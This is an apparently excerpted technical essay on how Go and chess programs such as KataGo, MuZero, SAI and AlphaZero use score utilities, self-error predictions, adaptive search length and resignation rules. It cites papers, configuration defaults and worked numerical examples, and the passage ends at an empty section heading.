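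In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In both board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout could vanish.

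One Gomoku search tree included stones placed on occupied points, as well as lines of play that continued past the end of the game. In one of those lines, White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the value estimate still correctly favored Black. Across 500 games, the estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end.

Guei and colleagues also suggest why MuZero plays well with a flawed model. In Go, individual estimates got worse with depth, but some were too high and others too low, so averaging partly cancelled the errors. The average of 15 or 30 successive estimates was much closer to the average for the real positions than single estimates were to their real counterparts. Q is also an average, so errors partly cancel there too. Accordingly, longer searches made MuZero stronger in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman its performance fell once searches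 reached thousands of visits.

Averaging made no significant difference in Pong, where the estimates were consistently too high or too low, because it cannot remove an error that always points the same way. The comparison used the network's own estimates for the real positions as its standard, so it measures the error added by imagining the moves. It does not detect errors in the network's estimates for the real positions.

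Even a direct measure of model error may not predict whether search will help. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two agents that plan three steps ahead with learned models but do not use MuZero's tree search. The two agents' models were about equally accurate at predicting the next state and the value of a series of actions, but planning improved TD-MPC2 and made MR.Q worse. One possible reason is that planning selects the actions with the highest estimates, so a few large overestimates can do more harm than many small errors. PUCT partly guards against this because an overestimated move attracts more visits, which may correct its average. In MuZero, however, the evaluations from those visits come from the same learned model.

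## Using score and ownership predictions in play

When every reasonable move in a Go game wins about 99% of the time, a search that maximizes only the chance of winning barely distinguishes between them, so the program may give away points for no benefit. The same problem arises when the program is far behind and every move wins about 1% of the time. Morandin, Amato and colleagues note in *SAI* that such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead, often win by small margins and play badly in handicap games.

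Maximizing the expected margin instead of the chance of winning would make the program weaker, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. KataGo's search mainly maximizes the chance of winning and adds a smaller reward for points.

### The score utility

In KataGo's search, the quantity that PUCT averages is a utility with two parts. The win utility is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so its expected value is v. For a game that ends with a margin of x points, the score utility is

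c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where b is the width of the board, c sets how much points count, and x₀ is the margin at which the score utility is zero. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens out far from it, so the score utility always lies between −c and +c. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that.

With c = 0.4 and b = 19, finishing 5 points above x₀ gives a score utility of 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(5/19) = 0.066. The win utility runs from −1 to +1, so one percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02 to it. The 5 points are worth about 3.3 percentage points of winning chance.

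| Points above x₀ | Score utility | Equivalent winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 17.6 |

Any win has a total utility of at least 0.6 and any loss has at most −0.6, so KataGo always rates a certain win above a certain loss. But it may choose a move with a slightly higher risk of losing if that move gains points. For example, a move that wins 96% of the time and finishes 5 points above x₀ has a utility of 0.92 + 0.066 = 0.986, slightly more than the 0.98 for a move that wins 99% of the time and finishes at x₀.

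At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the network's predicted final margin for the current position. If x₀ stayed at zero, the reward for extra points would almost disappear in lopsided games, where it is most needed. For a player who is 40 points ahead, 5 more points would then add only 0.011 to the reward, compared with 0.066 when x₀ is 40.

Because the curve flattens, it also discourages gambling for points. A guaranteed gain of 6 points is worth 0.078, while a 10% chance of gaining 60 is worth 0.032, although both add 6 points on average.

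These figures apply when the final margin is known, but the network predicts only a mean and a standard deviation for it. KataGo assumes a normal distribution and averages the score utility over it, using a precomputed table for speed. If the standard deviation is 24 points, raising the mean by 5 points adds 0.039 to the score utility instead of 0.066. In the earlier example, the smaller gain is enough to make the search choose the safer move.

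### The default settings

KataGo now divides the score utility into two parts. *gtp_example.cfg*, the example configuration file distributed with the program, listed these defaults in 2024:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Weight of winning | 1.0 |
| Weight of the static score utility | 0.10 |
| Weight of the dynamic score utility | 0.30 |
| Shift of the dynamic center toward zero | 20% |
| Scale of the dynamic curve | 0.75 |

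The two score weights add up to 0.40, the same as Wu's later value of c. KataGo centers the static part at zero and the dynamic part on the predicted margin, but moves the dynamic center 20% of the way back toward zero, up to a limit. If KataGo predicts it is 40 points ahead, the dynamic center is at about 32.

This shift makes KataGo play a little more carefully when it is ahead. The curve flattens above its center, so it falls more when a 40-point lead shrinks by 5 points than it rises when the lead grows by 5. When KataGo is 40 points behind, the center is at about −32 and the effect reverses, so it slightly favors a gamble with an average gain of zero points.

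A sample analysis in KataGo's documentation shows how much the score contributes to a move's utility. One move has a winning chance of 86.7%, which corresponds to a win utility of 0.733, and a total utility of 0.751, so the score contributes 0.018. Another move has an expected final margin about 5 points higher, and its score contributes 0.056. The extra 5 points therefore add 0.038, close to the figure from Wu's formula with a 24-point spread. The second move had only two visits, so the comparison is weak evidence about which move is better.

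### Which predictions affect the moves

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, however, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) write that KataGo uses its additional outputs only to speed up training, not in actual play. Their examples of these outputs are predictions of the opponent's next move and of ownership.

The statement is correct about the prediction of the opponent's next move. According to Wu's paper, KataGo trains this output only to improve the network and never uses it to play. But the statement is wrong about the score prediction, which the search uses to calculate the utility of every position it evaluates. The statement is correct about both predictions when KataGo plays without search, as in some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, because the program then chooses moves from the policy alone. Their experiments ran KataGo itself, so the error in the description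 wouldn't have changed the results.

KataGo's search also uses some newer outputs. According to the project's notes on its methods, the program weights evaluations using error predictions and uses a second policy to suggest moves that may turn out better than expected.

KataGo also uses its score prediction in training. About 5% of its training games give Black extra moves at the start, and in 90% of those games KataGo uses the predicted margin to set a komi that compensates White. The score utility gives KataGo something to learn from after the winner is clear, since each side can still gain or lose points.

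KataGo's ownership prediction doesn't enter the utility, and the search doesn't need a territory map at every position, much as Wang and colleagues describe. According to the configuration file, each stored network evaluation takes about 1.5 kilobytes of memory, or 3 kilobytes when the user asks for an ownership display. KataGo's documentation also warns that reporting ownership doubles memory use and slightly slows the program.

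As a small exception, KataGo's search code uses the ownership prediction for the current position to recognize KataGo's own territory at the end of the game. A default bonus of half a point encourages KataGo to finish in a more human way, by passing when appropriate, filling neutral points and not wasting moves inside that territory. The bonus can affect a choice between moves that are nearly equal in points, but it doesn't help KataGo decide which territory to fight for.

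People mainly use the ownership prediction to understand a position. In *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, Wu (posting as lightvector) showed Go players maps from an early network. KataGo can now report the predicted ownership of every point on the board, on a scale from −1 to +1, for the current position or after each candidate move. It can also report how much the prediction varies across the search, which helps identify unsettled groups.

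Go servers can use the same predictions to score finished games. A contributor to the Online Go Server forum thread *AI based score estimation and auto-scoring is now live* discusses a position in which both players have passed and regard a white stone as dead. KataGo predicts that the white stone is dead if Black moves next, but that the surrounding black stones are dead if White does. The contributor suggests using this disagreement to find areas that the players have not really settled. The ownership prediction forecasts further play, so it can differ from what two players believe they have agreed on.

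### Handicap games

A player who gives a handicap starts far behind, so the chance of winning is a poor guide to the next move. The score utility rewards reducing the deficit even before a win becomes likely. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, attributes KataGo's strong handicap play to this utility and says that ELF and other programs trained in AlphaZero's way play handicap games poorly.

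Version 1.3 added another method, which lets KataGo assume in a handicap game that it is stronger than its opponent and take more risks. The network learns to forecast games between unequal players because one side searches more than the other in some of its training games. By default, the assumed advantage can be up to 0.045 doublings of search for each point KataGo is behind. A 20-point deficit therefore allows up to 0.9 doublings, or about 1.9 times as many visits as the opponent.

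With the adjustment on, the value estimate v is a forecast of a game against a weaker version of KataGo, so the same position can have a higher value than it would between equal players. By default, KataGo leaves the adjustment out of the analysis it shows users.

### Expected score and lead

KataGo forecasts the margin in two ways. The expected score is the average final margin if KataGo played both sides from the current position. The lead is the number of points the side ahead would have to give up, through a change in komi, for each side to have a 50% chance of winning.

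Early versions showed users only the expected score. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, spook, Spight, lightvector and others argued about whether this number should be called points. Wu explained the difference with an example.

Suppose KataGo is slightly behind and has two candidate moves. Move X leads to a simple endgame and a certain loss by about 4 points. Move Y starts a complicated fight that KataGo usually loses badly but occasionally wins. KataGo chooses Y because X cannot win. Its games from this position end in an average loss of 20 points, so an expected score of −20 is accurate. But with 4 more points, KataGo could play X and have an even game, so its lead is −4.

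The expected score can therefore exaggerate mistakes. If a player in an even position wastes 4 points and ends up in this situation, the expected score falls from 0 to −20, while the lead falls only to −4.

The same thing happens in the opening. According to KataGo's release notes for version 1.3, older networks might value a free extra stone for Black at 20 points, although it should be worth about 14. Fourteen is twice the fair komi of about 7, because a player who passes at the start loses the advantage of moving first and gives it to the opponent. The losing side gives up the other 6 points on average by taking risks later in the game. The expected score therefore depends on KataGo's style of play. Wu found that it varied between training runs, and in one test run it underestimated differences.

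Wu therefore trained the network to predict the lead as well, and expected this to reduce self-play efficiency by several percent. A bug in this training made some early networks greatly underestimate leads beyond about 70 points, and KataGo's developers later fixed it.

The lead reported after a search can still include some of the effect that Wu wanted to remove. If the search predicts that KataGo will play Y, it averages the leads of positions after Y, where the points have usually already been lost. In Wu's example, the reported lead would then also be about −20. The separate lead output mainly removes the effect of risks too far ahead for the search to reach.

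In the same thread, dfan suggested showing both the lead and the expected score for a while, since the gap between them could be informative. Yakago thought two score estimates would be too many. Wu made the lead the standard number for users and kept the expected score available as an extra. In the sample analysis from KataGo's documentation, the lead is 8.2 points and the expected score is 10.5.

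The search utility still uses the expected score. Wu worried that replacing it with the lead would break the mathematical basis of the formula. It makes sense to add the win utility and the score utility because both are averages over the results of the same future games, whereas the lead describes a hypothetical game with a different komi.

### Predicting the winning chance for every komi

SAI, the program by Morandin and colleagues, takes a different approach and predicts how the chance of winning changes with komi. It is a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero's method. Its network replaces the value estimate with two numbers, α and β, and calculates

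winning chance with x bonus points = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the predicted difference in points on the board for the side to move, and k is the real komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The winning chance is 50% when x = −(α + k), so α + k is the lead. The parameter β describes how settled the game is. When β is high, a point or two of komi can decide the winner, but when it is low, even a large change has little effect.

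One game result is not enough to separate α and β, because many combinations of them give the same winning chance at a single komi. SAI therefore starts additional training games from positions where one side is well ahead and sets an unusual komi that makes the game even. Morandin and colleagues tested the method on a 7-by-7 board, where most training runs took less than a week on three personal computers and produced very strong players.

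To avoid wasting points, SAI averages its winning chance over a range of komi values, from the real komi toward one that would make the current position even. Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead and β, which sets how sharply the winning chance changes with each point, is 1. A mistake that loses 3 points lowers the winning chance at the real komi only from 99.995% to 99.91%, which a search could easily miss. If SAI averages over every komi between the real one and the even one, the value falls from 0.93 to 0.70. SAI sets this range from the position on the board and keeps it fixed during the search, so the range doesn't shift to offset points lost further down the tree.

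SAI can reward larger wins without a separate score utility, but its formula assumes that the winning chance rises smoothly with komi. Suppose one unresolved fight will leave White either 20 points ahead or 20 behind, with equal probability. White's winning chance then stays near 50% if komi changes by less than 20 points, and jumps to near 0% or 100% if it changes by more. No choice of the formula's parameters, α and β, can reproduce this pattern. KataGo's score prediction can represent the two outcomes as separate peaks, but its search reduces them to a mean and a standard deviation before it calculates the score utility.

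## Predicting its own error and acting on it

A value of 0 can describe a calm, even position or an unfinished fight, but the estimate for the fight is likely to change a lot within a few moves. An agent that could predict this could rely on its estimate for the calm position and search the fight further. KataGo's network therefore has outputs that predict its own errors. Other agents use similar predictions to choose which positions to practice and when to end a search.

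### What the error predictions forecast

Training the network to predict the gap between its value estimate v and the final result would teach it very little. If v is well calibrated and every game ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1), the average squared error is 1 − v², which depends only on v. When v is 0, for example, the average squared error is 1 in both a calm position and a fight.

KataGo instead compares its estimate with what its own search finds over the next few turns. In KataGo's methods document, the target at turn t is a weighted average of root values from the training game:

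(1 − λ) Σ λ^(t′ − t) · (root value at turn t′)

The sum covers the current turn and all later ones. On a full-sized board λ is about 5/6, so the current turn gets 17% of the weight and the next turn gets 14%. The average therefore reflects roughly the next six turns.

One output forecasts this average. Another, the error prediction, forecasts the squared difference between that forecast and the actual average. If the network forecasts +0.2 and the actual average is +0.6, the squared difference is 0.16. Two other outputs do the same for the score.

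When the error prediction is wrong, training corrects only that prediction and not the value forecast, because the network could otherwise make its errors easier to predict by changing its values. The loss also grows more slowly for extreme misses, so that a few positions don't dominate training.

Training on short-term forecasts also seems to make KataGo's networks slightly better at predicting the final result, although its developers have tested this only partially. The forecasts cover horizons of about 6, 16 and 50 turns, and these targets are less noisy than a single win or loss at the end of the game.

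KataGo's developers checked the error predictions by looking at positions. The predicted error is low in calm positions, including many openings, rises sharply when a fight breaks out, and falls again when the fight is settled. But the training target comes from KataGo's own search, so if the search misjudges a group of stones in the same way for the next 20 moves, the root values match the mistaken estimate and the network learns to predict a small error.

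### Using the predictions in search

When KataGo averages the values in its search, it gives less weight to visits where the network predicts a larger error for the new position. Suppose a move has had two visits, one with a value of +0.4 and a predicted error of 0.1, the other with a value of −0.2 and a predicted error of 0.3. The plain average is +0.1. If the weights are inversely proportional to the errors, the first visit counts three times as much as the second, and the average is +0.25. KataGo adds a small constant to every predicted error so that no single visit can dominate the average.

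The weights also replace the visit counts in PUCT, the rule that picks the next move to explore. An uncertain evaluation counts as only a fraction of a visit, so the move keeps more of its exploration bonus and the search returns to it sooner.

Since June 2023, KataGo has also used error predictions to train a second policy, the optimistic policy. It learns from the same search results as the ordinary policy, but mostly from positions that turned out much better than expected for the side to move. KataGo measures the surprise as

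z = (actual short-term value − forecast) / √(predicted squared error)

and gives the position a training weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−3(z − 1.5))), plus a similar term for the score, up to a total of 1. If the forecast was +0.2, the typical error 0.2 and the actual value +0.6, then z is 2 and the value term is 0.82. With a typical error of 0.4, the same result is less surprising, z is 1, and the term is only 0.18.

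Using the optimistic policy for both sides in the search adds about 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings. KataGo's developers don't know exactly why. The policy may lead the search to try the first moves of tactics that the network alone would miss. It may also give less probability to the pointless delaying moves that a losing player makes. When they introduced the policy, the developers left it out of self-play because they were unsure what would happen if its bias fed back into KataGo's training data.

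### Exploring more where values vary

KataGo also measures how much the values in a search vary. At each position in the tree, it sets the constant c, which scales the exploration bonus, roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the utilities found below that position. If all the differences between moves doubled, c would have to double too for the search to proceed the same way, so no single constant suits both a quiet endgame and a fight. For positions with few visits, KataGo mixes in a default standard deviation.

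KataGo 1.9.0, released in June 2021, introduced both this scaling and the error-weighted visits. It was about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, which corresponds to an expected score of 61%. The previous release could have gained about 25 Elo from a better constant c, so the two methods together account for about 50 Elo. KataGo's methods document doesn't give separate figures for each.

An attempt to extend variance-based exploration to chess failed. *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Růžička, 2023) tested it in CrazyAra, an open-source program for chess and crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The unmodified program came first in every tournament. The most promising modified version, which added half of a move's variance to its PUCT score, lost all six direct matches, by margins from 5.9 Elo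 (±17.4) to 35.8 Elo (±15.9). It would have narrowly won the closest match if games abandoned because of crashes were excluded, but most crashes came in lost positions, so excluding those games probably overstates its strength.

A version meant to copy KataGo did far worse, with relative ratings between −217 and −1,079, but it doesn't seem to have used KataGo's method. As Růžička describes it, the program multiplied each move's exploration bonus by that move's own standard deviation, which started at zero, so a move with fewer than two visits had no bonus. KataGo applies one scale to all the moves from a position and never starts it at zero. The milder versions are better evidence against the idea in chess, as is Růžička's report that the developers of Leela Chess Zero tried several uses of variance and abandoned them all.

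Růžička also planned to train an error prediction for CrazyAra but ran out of time. In the crazyhouse games collected for that training, the network's value differed from the value after a 400-position search by 0.53 on average. Errors that large leave plenty of room for improvement, but an error prediction helps only if the network can predict which positions have them, and the average doesn't show whether it can.

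### Correcting errors that recur in a search

The same tactic can appear in hundreds of branches of a search tree. If the network overrates it, the search must find the refutation separately in each branch. KataGo's subtree value bias correction uses the errors found in some branches to correct the network's estimates in others.

For each position that the search has explored further, KataGo computes the observed error, which is the network's first estimate minus the average value of the positions after it. It then groups positions that share the last two moves, the player who moved last, and the 5-by-5 pattern of stones around the last move. The bias of a group is its average observed error, with each position weighted by the number of its later visits raised to the power 0.8. KataGo subtracts 35% of this bias from the network's estimate for every position in the group.

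Suppose the network valued one position in a group at +0.30, but 100 later visits average −0.10, an error of 0.40. It valued another at +0.20, and 10 later visits average +0.10, an error of 0.10. The errors have weights of 39.8 and 6.3, so the bias, their weighted average, is 0.36. When the search reaches the same pattern in a new branch and the network values that position at +0.25, KataGo instead uses 0.25 − 0.35 × 0.36 = 0.12.

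KataGo shares the network's evaluation errors between branches of the search, which added 30 to 60 Elo in its tests. The network's mistake about a local tactic may be much the same in every branch, even though the value of the position depends on the rest of the board. Older Go programs shared the values of moves instead, which stopped helping once neural networks could judge the whole board. In chess, Stockfish 18 uses a feature called correction history, which also adjusts evaluations based on patterns found during the search.

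The correction depends on grouping similar positions. After a pass there is no local pattern to compare, so KataGo's groups could mix unrelated positions. An October 2025 update stopped applying the correction after passes, according to the release history under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The same update added an optional cache for people who analyze games with KataGo. With the cache, if the search finds a good move it had overlooked and the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the move from there too.

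Since April 2025, KataGo's training data has included the win rate and score that the search finds after each move it examines, and a new network format can predict them. The search did not use these predictions when they were introduced. In May 2026, KataGo added experimental code for training transformers, along with a much faster training method called Muon. The playing program could not run transformers until that summer.

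All the Elo gains above come from tests of the older convolutional networks between 2020 and 2023. The variance scaling and bias correction are part of the search, so they don't depend on the type of network. But if transformers misread fewer fights, as AI Sensei reports, these methods have fewer errors to correct and may add less strength.

### Training on the positions the agent got wrong

An agent can also use its errors to decide what to learn from. KataGo compares the policy before each full search with the probabilities the search produces, and trains more often on positions where the two differ strongly. It spreads half of the total training weight evenly over the fully searched positions in a game and divides the other half in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If three positions have a divergence of 0.1 and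 a fourth has 1.7, the first three each get a weight of 0.6 and the fourth gets 2.2. The fourth position then enters the training data twice, with a 20% chance of a third copy. Braun uses a similar method in chess but draws 30% of positions at random, because a large difference can also come from a noisy search or an outdated target.

These methods reuse positions that the agent has already played. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a program that instead plays additional games from uncertain positions. It measures uncertainty by the label change rate, the probability that two independent games from the same position end with different results. If the side to move wins with probability p, this rate is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% in an even position and 9.5% when p is 0.95. The program estimates the rate from the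 search value and updates the estimate with the results it observes. The estimates differed from the measured rates by an average of 0.02.

From an uncertain position, the program starts a new branch with one of the search's runner-up moves. Cheng and colleagues chose runners-up because, when a deeper search changed the best move, the new move was among the top three runners-up 79% of the time. The program then combines the branches' results into a less noisy value label. Ten variations per game worked best. Cheng and colleagues report that sample efficiency, the improvement gained from a given amount of data, rose by 58.5% early in training on 9-by-9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on full-sized Go. These labels may be biased, since some of the combined results follow moves that the agent would not normally have chosen.

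Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, train the network to find positions worth replaying. They define a position's regret as the squared difference between the search values and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. The program keeps a list of high-regret positions, drawn from both games and search trees, and starts half its games from them. Positions that appear only in a search tree have no final result, so the program must predict their regret.

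The size of the regret was hard to predict because most positions have almost none and the agent soon improves on the ones it replays. Tsai and colleagues therefore added an output that only ranks positions by regret. It found positions with higher actual regret than the output that predicted the size did, and programs trained with it were stronger in all three games tested.

With small networks, the method beat standard AlphaZero by 76 Elo in 9-by-9 Go, 70 in 10-by-10 Othello and 84 in 11-by-11 Hex. It also beat Go-Exploit, which restarts from saved positions chosen at random, by 89 Elo on average. Each method trained on the same number of positions, but the extra outputs made training about 25% slower. With a larger network, the slowdown was only about 3%. In that test, Tsai and colleagues continued training a strong 9-by-9 Go program that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. Its win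 rate rose to 78.2% after further training with regret, compared with 70.2% with standard AlphaZero and 69.2% with Go-Exploit.

Regret mixes the agent's mistakes with ordinary uncertainty. A perfectly calibrated value of 0 still has a squared error of 1 when the game has a winner, so a high-regret position may just be one that either side can win. In Go, the average regret of listed positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the list to 0.296 when they left. Tsai and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent corrected its mistakes, but some of the fall would happen without learning, because the program lists positions after unusually surprising results and the next result is likely to be less surprising. The gains in playing strength don't have this problem.

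### Stopping when the move is unlikely to change

If the network's first choice is already the best move, a long search wastes time. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) searched full-sized Go positions with 6,400 visits each. A single visit was enough in more than 62% of them, and the average number needed was 692.

To train a program to recognize such positions, they treat the values after the full search as the truth. A search is uncertain after n visits if, at that point or later, its leading move is worse than the best move by more than a set tolerance, according to those final values. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and moves A, B and C end at 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10. If B leads at first, C takes the lead at 200 visits, and A takes it at 500, then the search is uncertain until visit 500. If the lead passed directly from B to A, the search would not be uncertain, because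 B's final value is within 0.05 of A's.

Lan and colleagues tested three ways to predict this uncertainty. The simplest uses the policy's highest move probability. Another applies a separate network to the position before the search starts. The most detailed uses a network that also receives each move's share of visits, average value and spread of values, both for the whole search and for its most recent half. The recent figures can show that the search is shifting toward a different move.

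All three were more than 92% accurate, but that figure alone is weak evidence, because few positions needed a long search. In Lan and colleagues' main test game, NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, fewer than 10% of positions needed more than 160 visits. A program that always stopped at 160 visits would be right more than 90% of the time and would still make serious mistakes in the remaining positions. They therefore set strict thresholds, meant to catch more than 96% of the positions that need more search. The program checks the prediction at a few fixed points and continues searching unless the predicted uncertainty is very low.

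The better test is playing strength. In these matches, the opponent always used the full number of visits:

| Game | Full search | Checks | Average visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoGo | 1,600 | Before the search | 801 | 49% |
| NoGo | 1,600 | Before the search and at 800 | 591 | 48.5% |
| NoGo | 6,400 | Before the search, at 800 and at 1,600 | 2,539 | 46.5% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 1,600 | Before the search, at 160, 400 and 800 | 950 | 45.3% |

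A win rate of 46.5% is a loss of about 24 Elo, with 60% fewer visits. An ordinary search cut to 2,400 visits won 34% of its games against a search of 6,400 visits, a loss of about 115 Elo. The saved visits can also go to harder positions. The NoGo program, with a limit of 4,000 visits and an average of 1,584, beat a fixed search of 1,600 visits in 61.4% of games.

A simpler rule, which needs no prediction, stops the search when the second most-visited move could not catch up even if it received every remaining visit. This never changes the move the search chooses, but it can't end the search before half the visits are used. With this rule alone, an ordinary NoGo search needed 964 visits on average to win more than 48% of its games. When Lan and colleagues combined the rule with their predictions, the search needed only 555 visits to win 48.5%.

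### Why saving search can make training worse

Lan and colleagues also suggested using their method in self-play. However, a search long enough to choose a good move may still be too short to train the policy. Braun tried three ways of adapting search length while training a chess program.

The simplest rule was to stop searching when no other move seemed likely to overtake the leader. By an optimistic estimate, this would save only about 6% of all planned visits. The more serious problem was that a simple threshold tended to stop the search in contested positions where one move had a moderate lead, which is where further search helped most. Further search changed little when the visits were spread widely or the game was already decided. Braun dropped the rule before testing it in matches.

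Next, Braun trained an output to predict how closely searches of various lengths would match a very deep search. The program used these predictions to give contested positions more visits and easy ones fewer. Its searches matched deep search about as well as an even allocation with 18% more visits, while using about 3% fewer visits than standard. However, the chess programs trained with this method were 60 to 100 Elo weaker than comparable ones trained without it.

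Braun's explanation is that the network can learn almost nothing from a target even when it is close to the result of a deep search. Suppose the policy gives a move 90%, a short search 91% and a deep search 92%. The two searches nearly agree, so the allocation of visits looks efficient, but training on the short search's result barely changes the policy. More than a third of positions received only about 36% of the usual visits, and almost 9% received an eighth. The targets from these short searches stayed close to the policy's existing probabilities, yet counted as much in training as those from long searches. KataGo also uses fast searches but avoids this problem because it normally leaves those positions out of the training data.

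A wrong prediction may also do further harm. If the network overlooks a strong move and also predicts that the position is easy, the agent searches it only briefly and probably won't find the move. The resulting training target then repeats the mistake. Braun did not test either explanation separately.

The last version made its decision during the search, using the developing tree instead of a prediction made in advance, and no longer measurably harmed training. Braun compared two settings of this version with the standard program, starting from the same network and training data. The standard program was 1.7 Elo (±9.9) stronger than one and 4.2 Elo (±10.1) weaker than the other, both within the margin of error.

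The more aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the search but shortened the training cycle by only about 3%. Self-play and training run at the same time on the same processors, and most of the skipped search had not been delaying training. Braun estimates that the faster cycle added about one Elo over three hours, too little for the experiment to detect.

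## Deciding whether to resign or play on

When one of these programs predicts that it will lose, it can resign. In self-play this saves computation, but the recorded loss is then a prediction rather than the result of a finished game. The network trains on it like any other loss.

A resignation rule specifies which value the program checks, how low that value must be, and how many turns it must stay that low. It may also require both sides to agree.

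### Which value to check

The 2016 version of AlphaGo resigned if the average value of its best move after a search was below −0.8, equivalent to an expected score of 10%. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero resigns only if the root value and the value of the best move are both below the resignation threshold. Braun's chess program applies the same test.

A program that resigns only when both the root value and the best move's value are low can't resign more often than one that checks either value alone. The root value can be too low because it includes visits to bad moves. Suppose the threshold is −0.9, and a search has made 50 visits to a move that averages −0.82 and 50 to moves that average −1. The root value is −0.91, so a program that checked only the root would resign. But the move it would play is the better one, whose value is above the threshold and corresponds to an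 expected score of 9%.

Checking the root value can also prevent a mistaken resignation, depending on what "best move" means, which Silver and colleagues do not define. If it means the most-visited move, that move may look lost while a less explored one looks better. For example, with 60 visits to a move at −0.95 and 40 to another at −0.75, the root value is −0.87 and the program plays on. If it means the move with the highest average value, the root value adds almost nothing, because it is an average across the moves and can't be higher than the best one's value. The only exception is the network's first estimate of the position, which counts as one extra visit in the root value.

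Both values come from the same network and the same search. If the network wrongly treats a group of stones as dead in every line, both will be too low.

### How low, for how long, and who must agree

A lower threshold saves less computation but causes fewer false resignations, in which a side gives up a game that it would not have lost. In chess, a false resignation may give up a draw rather than a win. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues retrained AlphaZero to study which human chess concepts its network learns (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). In 80% of the self-play games, a side resigned when its expected score was 5% or less (v = −0.9). The other 20% were continuation games, in which neither side could resign.

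AlphaGo Zero adjusts its resignation threshold to keep false resignations below 5%. It measures them by continuing games past the point where it would have resigned and checking how often the resigning side goes on to win. Braun's program also adjusts its threshold, between −0.99 and −0.70.

A fixed resignation threshold would be hard to interpret in Braun's program. To favor quick wins, its search multiplies each value by 0.99 for every ply (one player's move) on the way back to the root. A certain loss therefore counts as −0.92 if it is 8 plies ahead and −0.82 if it is 20 plies ahead, so a value of −0.9 no longer means an expected score of 5%.

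A single low value may come from a search that missed a good defense, so KataGo's match settings require a low value on three turns in a row before it resigns. If its values on successive turns are −0.93, −0.86, −0.94, −0.95 and −0.96, KataGo resigns on the fifth turn, because −0.86 is not low enough and restarts the count. Waiting helps if the next search corrects the mistake, but not if the network makes the same mistake every turn.

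KataGo also allows resignation in gating games, which test whether a new network is good enough to take over self-play. The new network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. A player resigns only if both networks have estimated its win rate at below 5% on each of the last five turns. If only the player's own estimates counted, a new network that underrated its positions could resign games it could have won, and the test would underestimate its playing strength. Requiring both players' estimates would help less in self-play, where the same network evaluates the position for both sides. It is usually impossible against an outside opponent, because the program has no access to that opponent's estimates.

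Wu set a stricter resignation threshold, a win rate of 2%, for the matches comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. A false resignation in those games would have distorted the ratings but not entered the training data.

| Program or games | Value checked | Resigns at or below | Turns in a row | Must both sides agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Best move | −0.8 (10%) | – | No |
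| AlphaGo Zero | Root and best move | Adjusted during training | – | No |
| AlphaZero, retrained by McGrath and colleagues | Value, type not specified | −0.9 (5%), in 80% of games | – | No |
| Braun's chess program | Root and best visited move | Adjusted, −0.99 to −0.70 | – | No |
| KataGo, gating games | Win rate after search | −0.9 (5%) | 5 | Yes |
| KataGo, test matches | Win rate | −0.96 (2%) | – | No |
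| KataGo, match defaults | Win utility | −0.9 (5%) | 3 | No |

The percentages are expected scores. A dash means that the published rule does not mention a number of turns.

### KataGo's match settings

The match defaults in the table come from *gtp_example.cfg*, as it stood in 2024. A log from KataGo's tests, *rules.txt.log*, lists the same threshold and number of turns. The developers had already adjusted the defaults once. According to the notes for an older KataGo release, the change should make the program resign "slightly more aggressively".

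KataGo compares only the win utility with the resignation threshold. It leaves out the score utility, which also affects its choice of moves, so it may resign a game that it is losing by half a point. An optional setting prevents it from resigning when the estimated score difference is no more than a chosen number of points. The suggested value in the configuration file is 10, but the setting is off.

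The file has no separate resignation setting for handicap games, where a fixed threshold makes the least sense. KataGo started the deciding game against Shin Jin-seo 18.5 points behind. A minimum difference of 10 points would still have allowed it to resign at that point. A minimum of 20 would have prevented that, but would also have kept KataGo playing hopeless endgames when 15 points behind. Users can also turn resignation off.

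When KataGo gives its opponent a handicap, its default settings treat it as the stronger player. This raises the win rates it uses during play, which should make it resign later. The win rates shown to users don't include this adjustment, so a displayed win rate of 1% doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo is below its resignation threshold.

KataGo also saves time when its estimated win rate is above 95%, by cutting its search to 40% of the usual length, or from 500 visits to 200 with the limit in the example file. According to the file, this is a courtesy to human opponents and is best turned off in controlled tests. If the estimate is wrong, KataGo shortens its search in a position that needs extra searching.

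### What resignation saves and what it costs

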